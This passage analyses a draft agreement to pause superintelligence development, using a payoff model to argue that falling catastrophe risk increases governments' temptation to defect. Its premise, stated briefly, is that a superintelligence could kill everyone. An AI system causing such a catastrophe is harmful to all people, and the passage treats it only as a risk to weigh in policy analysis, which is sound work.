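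In the commentary on their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat "illusory" because nobody can win a race to build superintelligence that kills everyone. If governments accept this argument, each one's best choice is to hold back as long as the others do.

As safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, it also weakens the deterrent to defecting. Suppose a party gets 3 by holding back while the others do, 5 by building superintelligence alone if all goes well, and −20 if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *r*, building alone is worth 5 − 25*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is 0, so the party holds back. Below 8 per cent, it is more than 3, and the party is tempted to defect. If the others refuse to resume until the risk is below 1 per cent, the temptation lasts while the risk falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. A government that underestimates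 the risk would be tempted sooner, perhaps while its rivals still believed that nobody had a reason to cheat.
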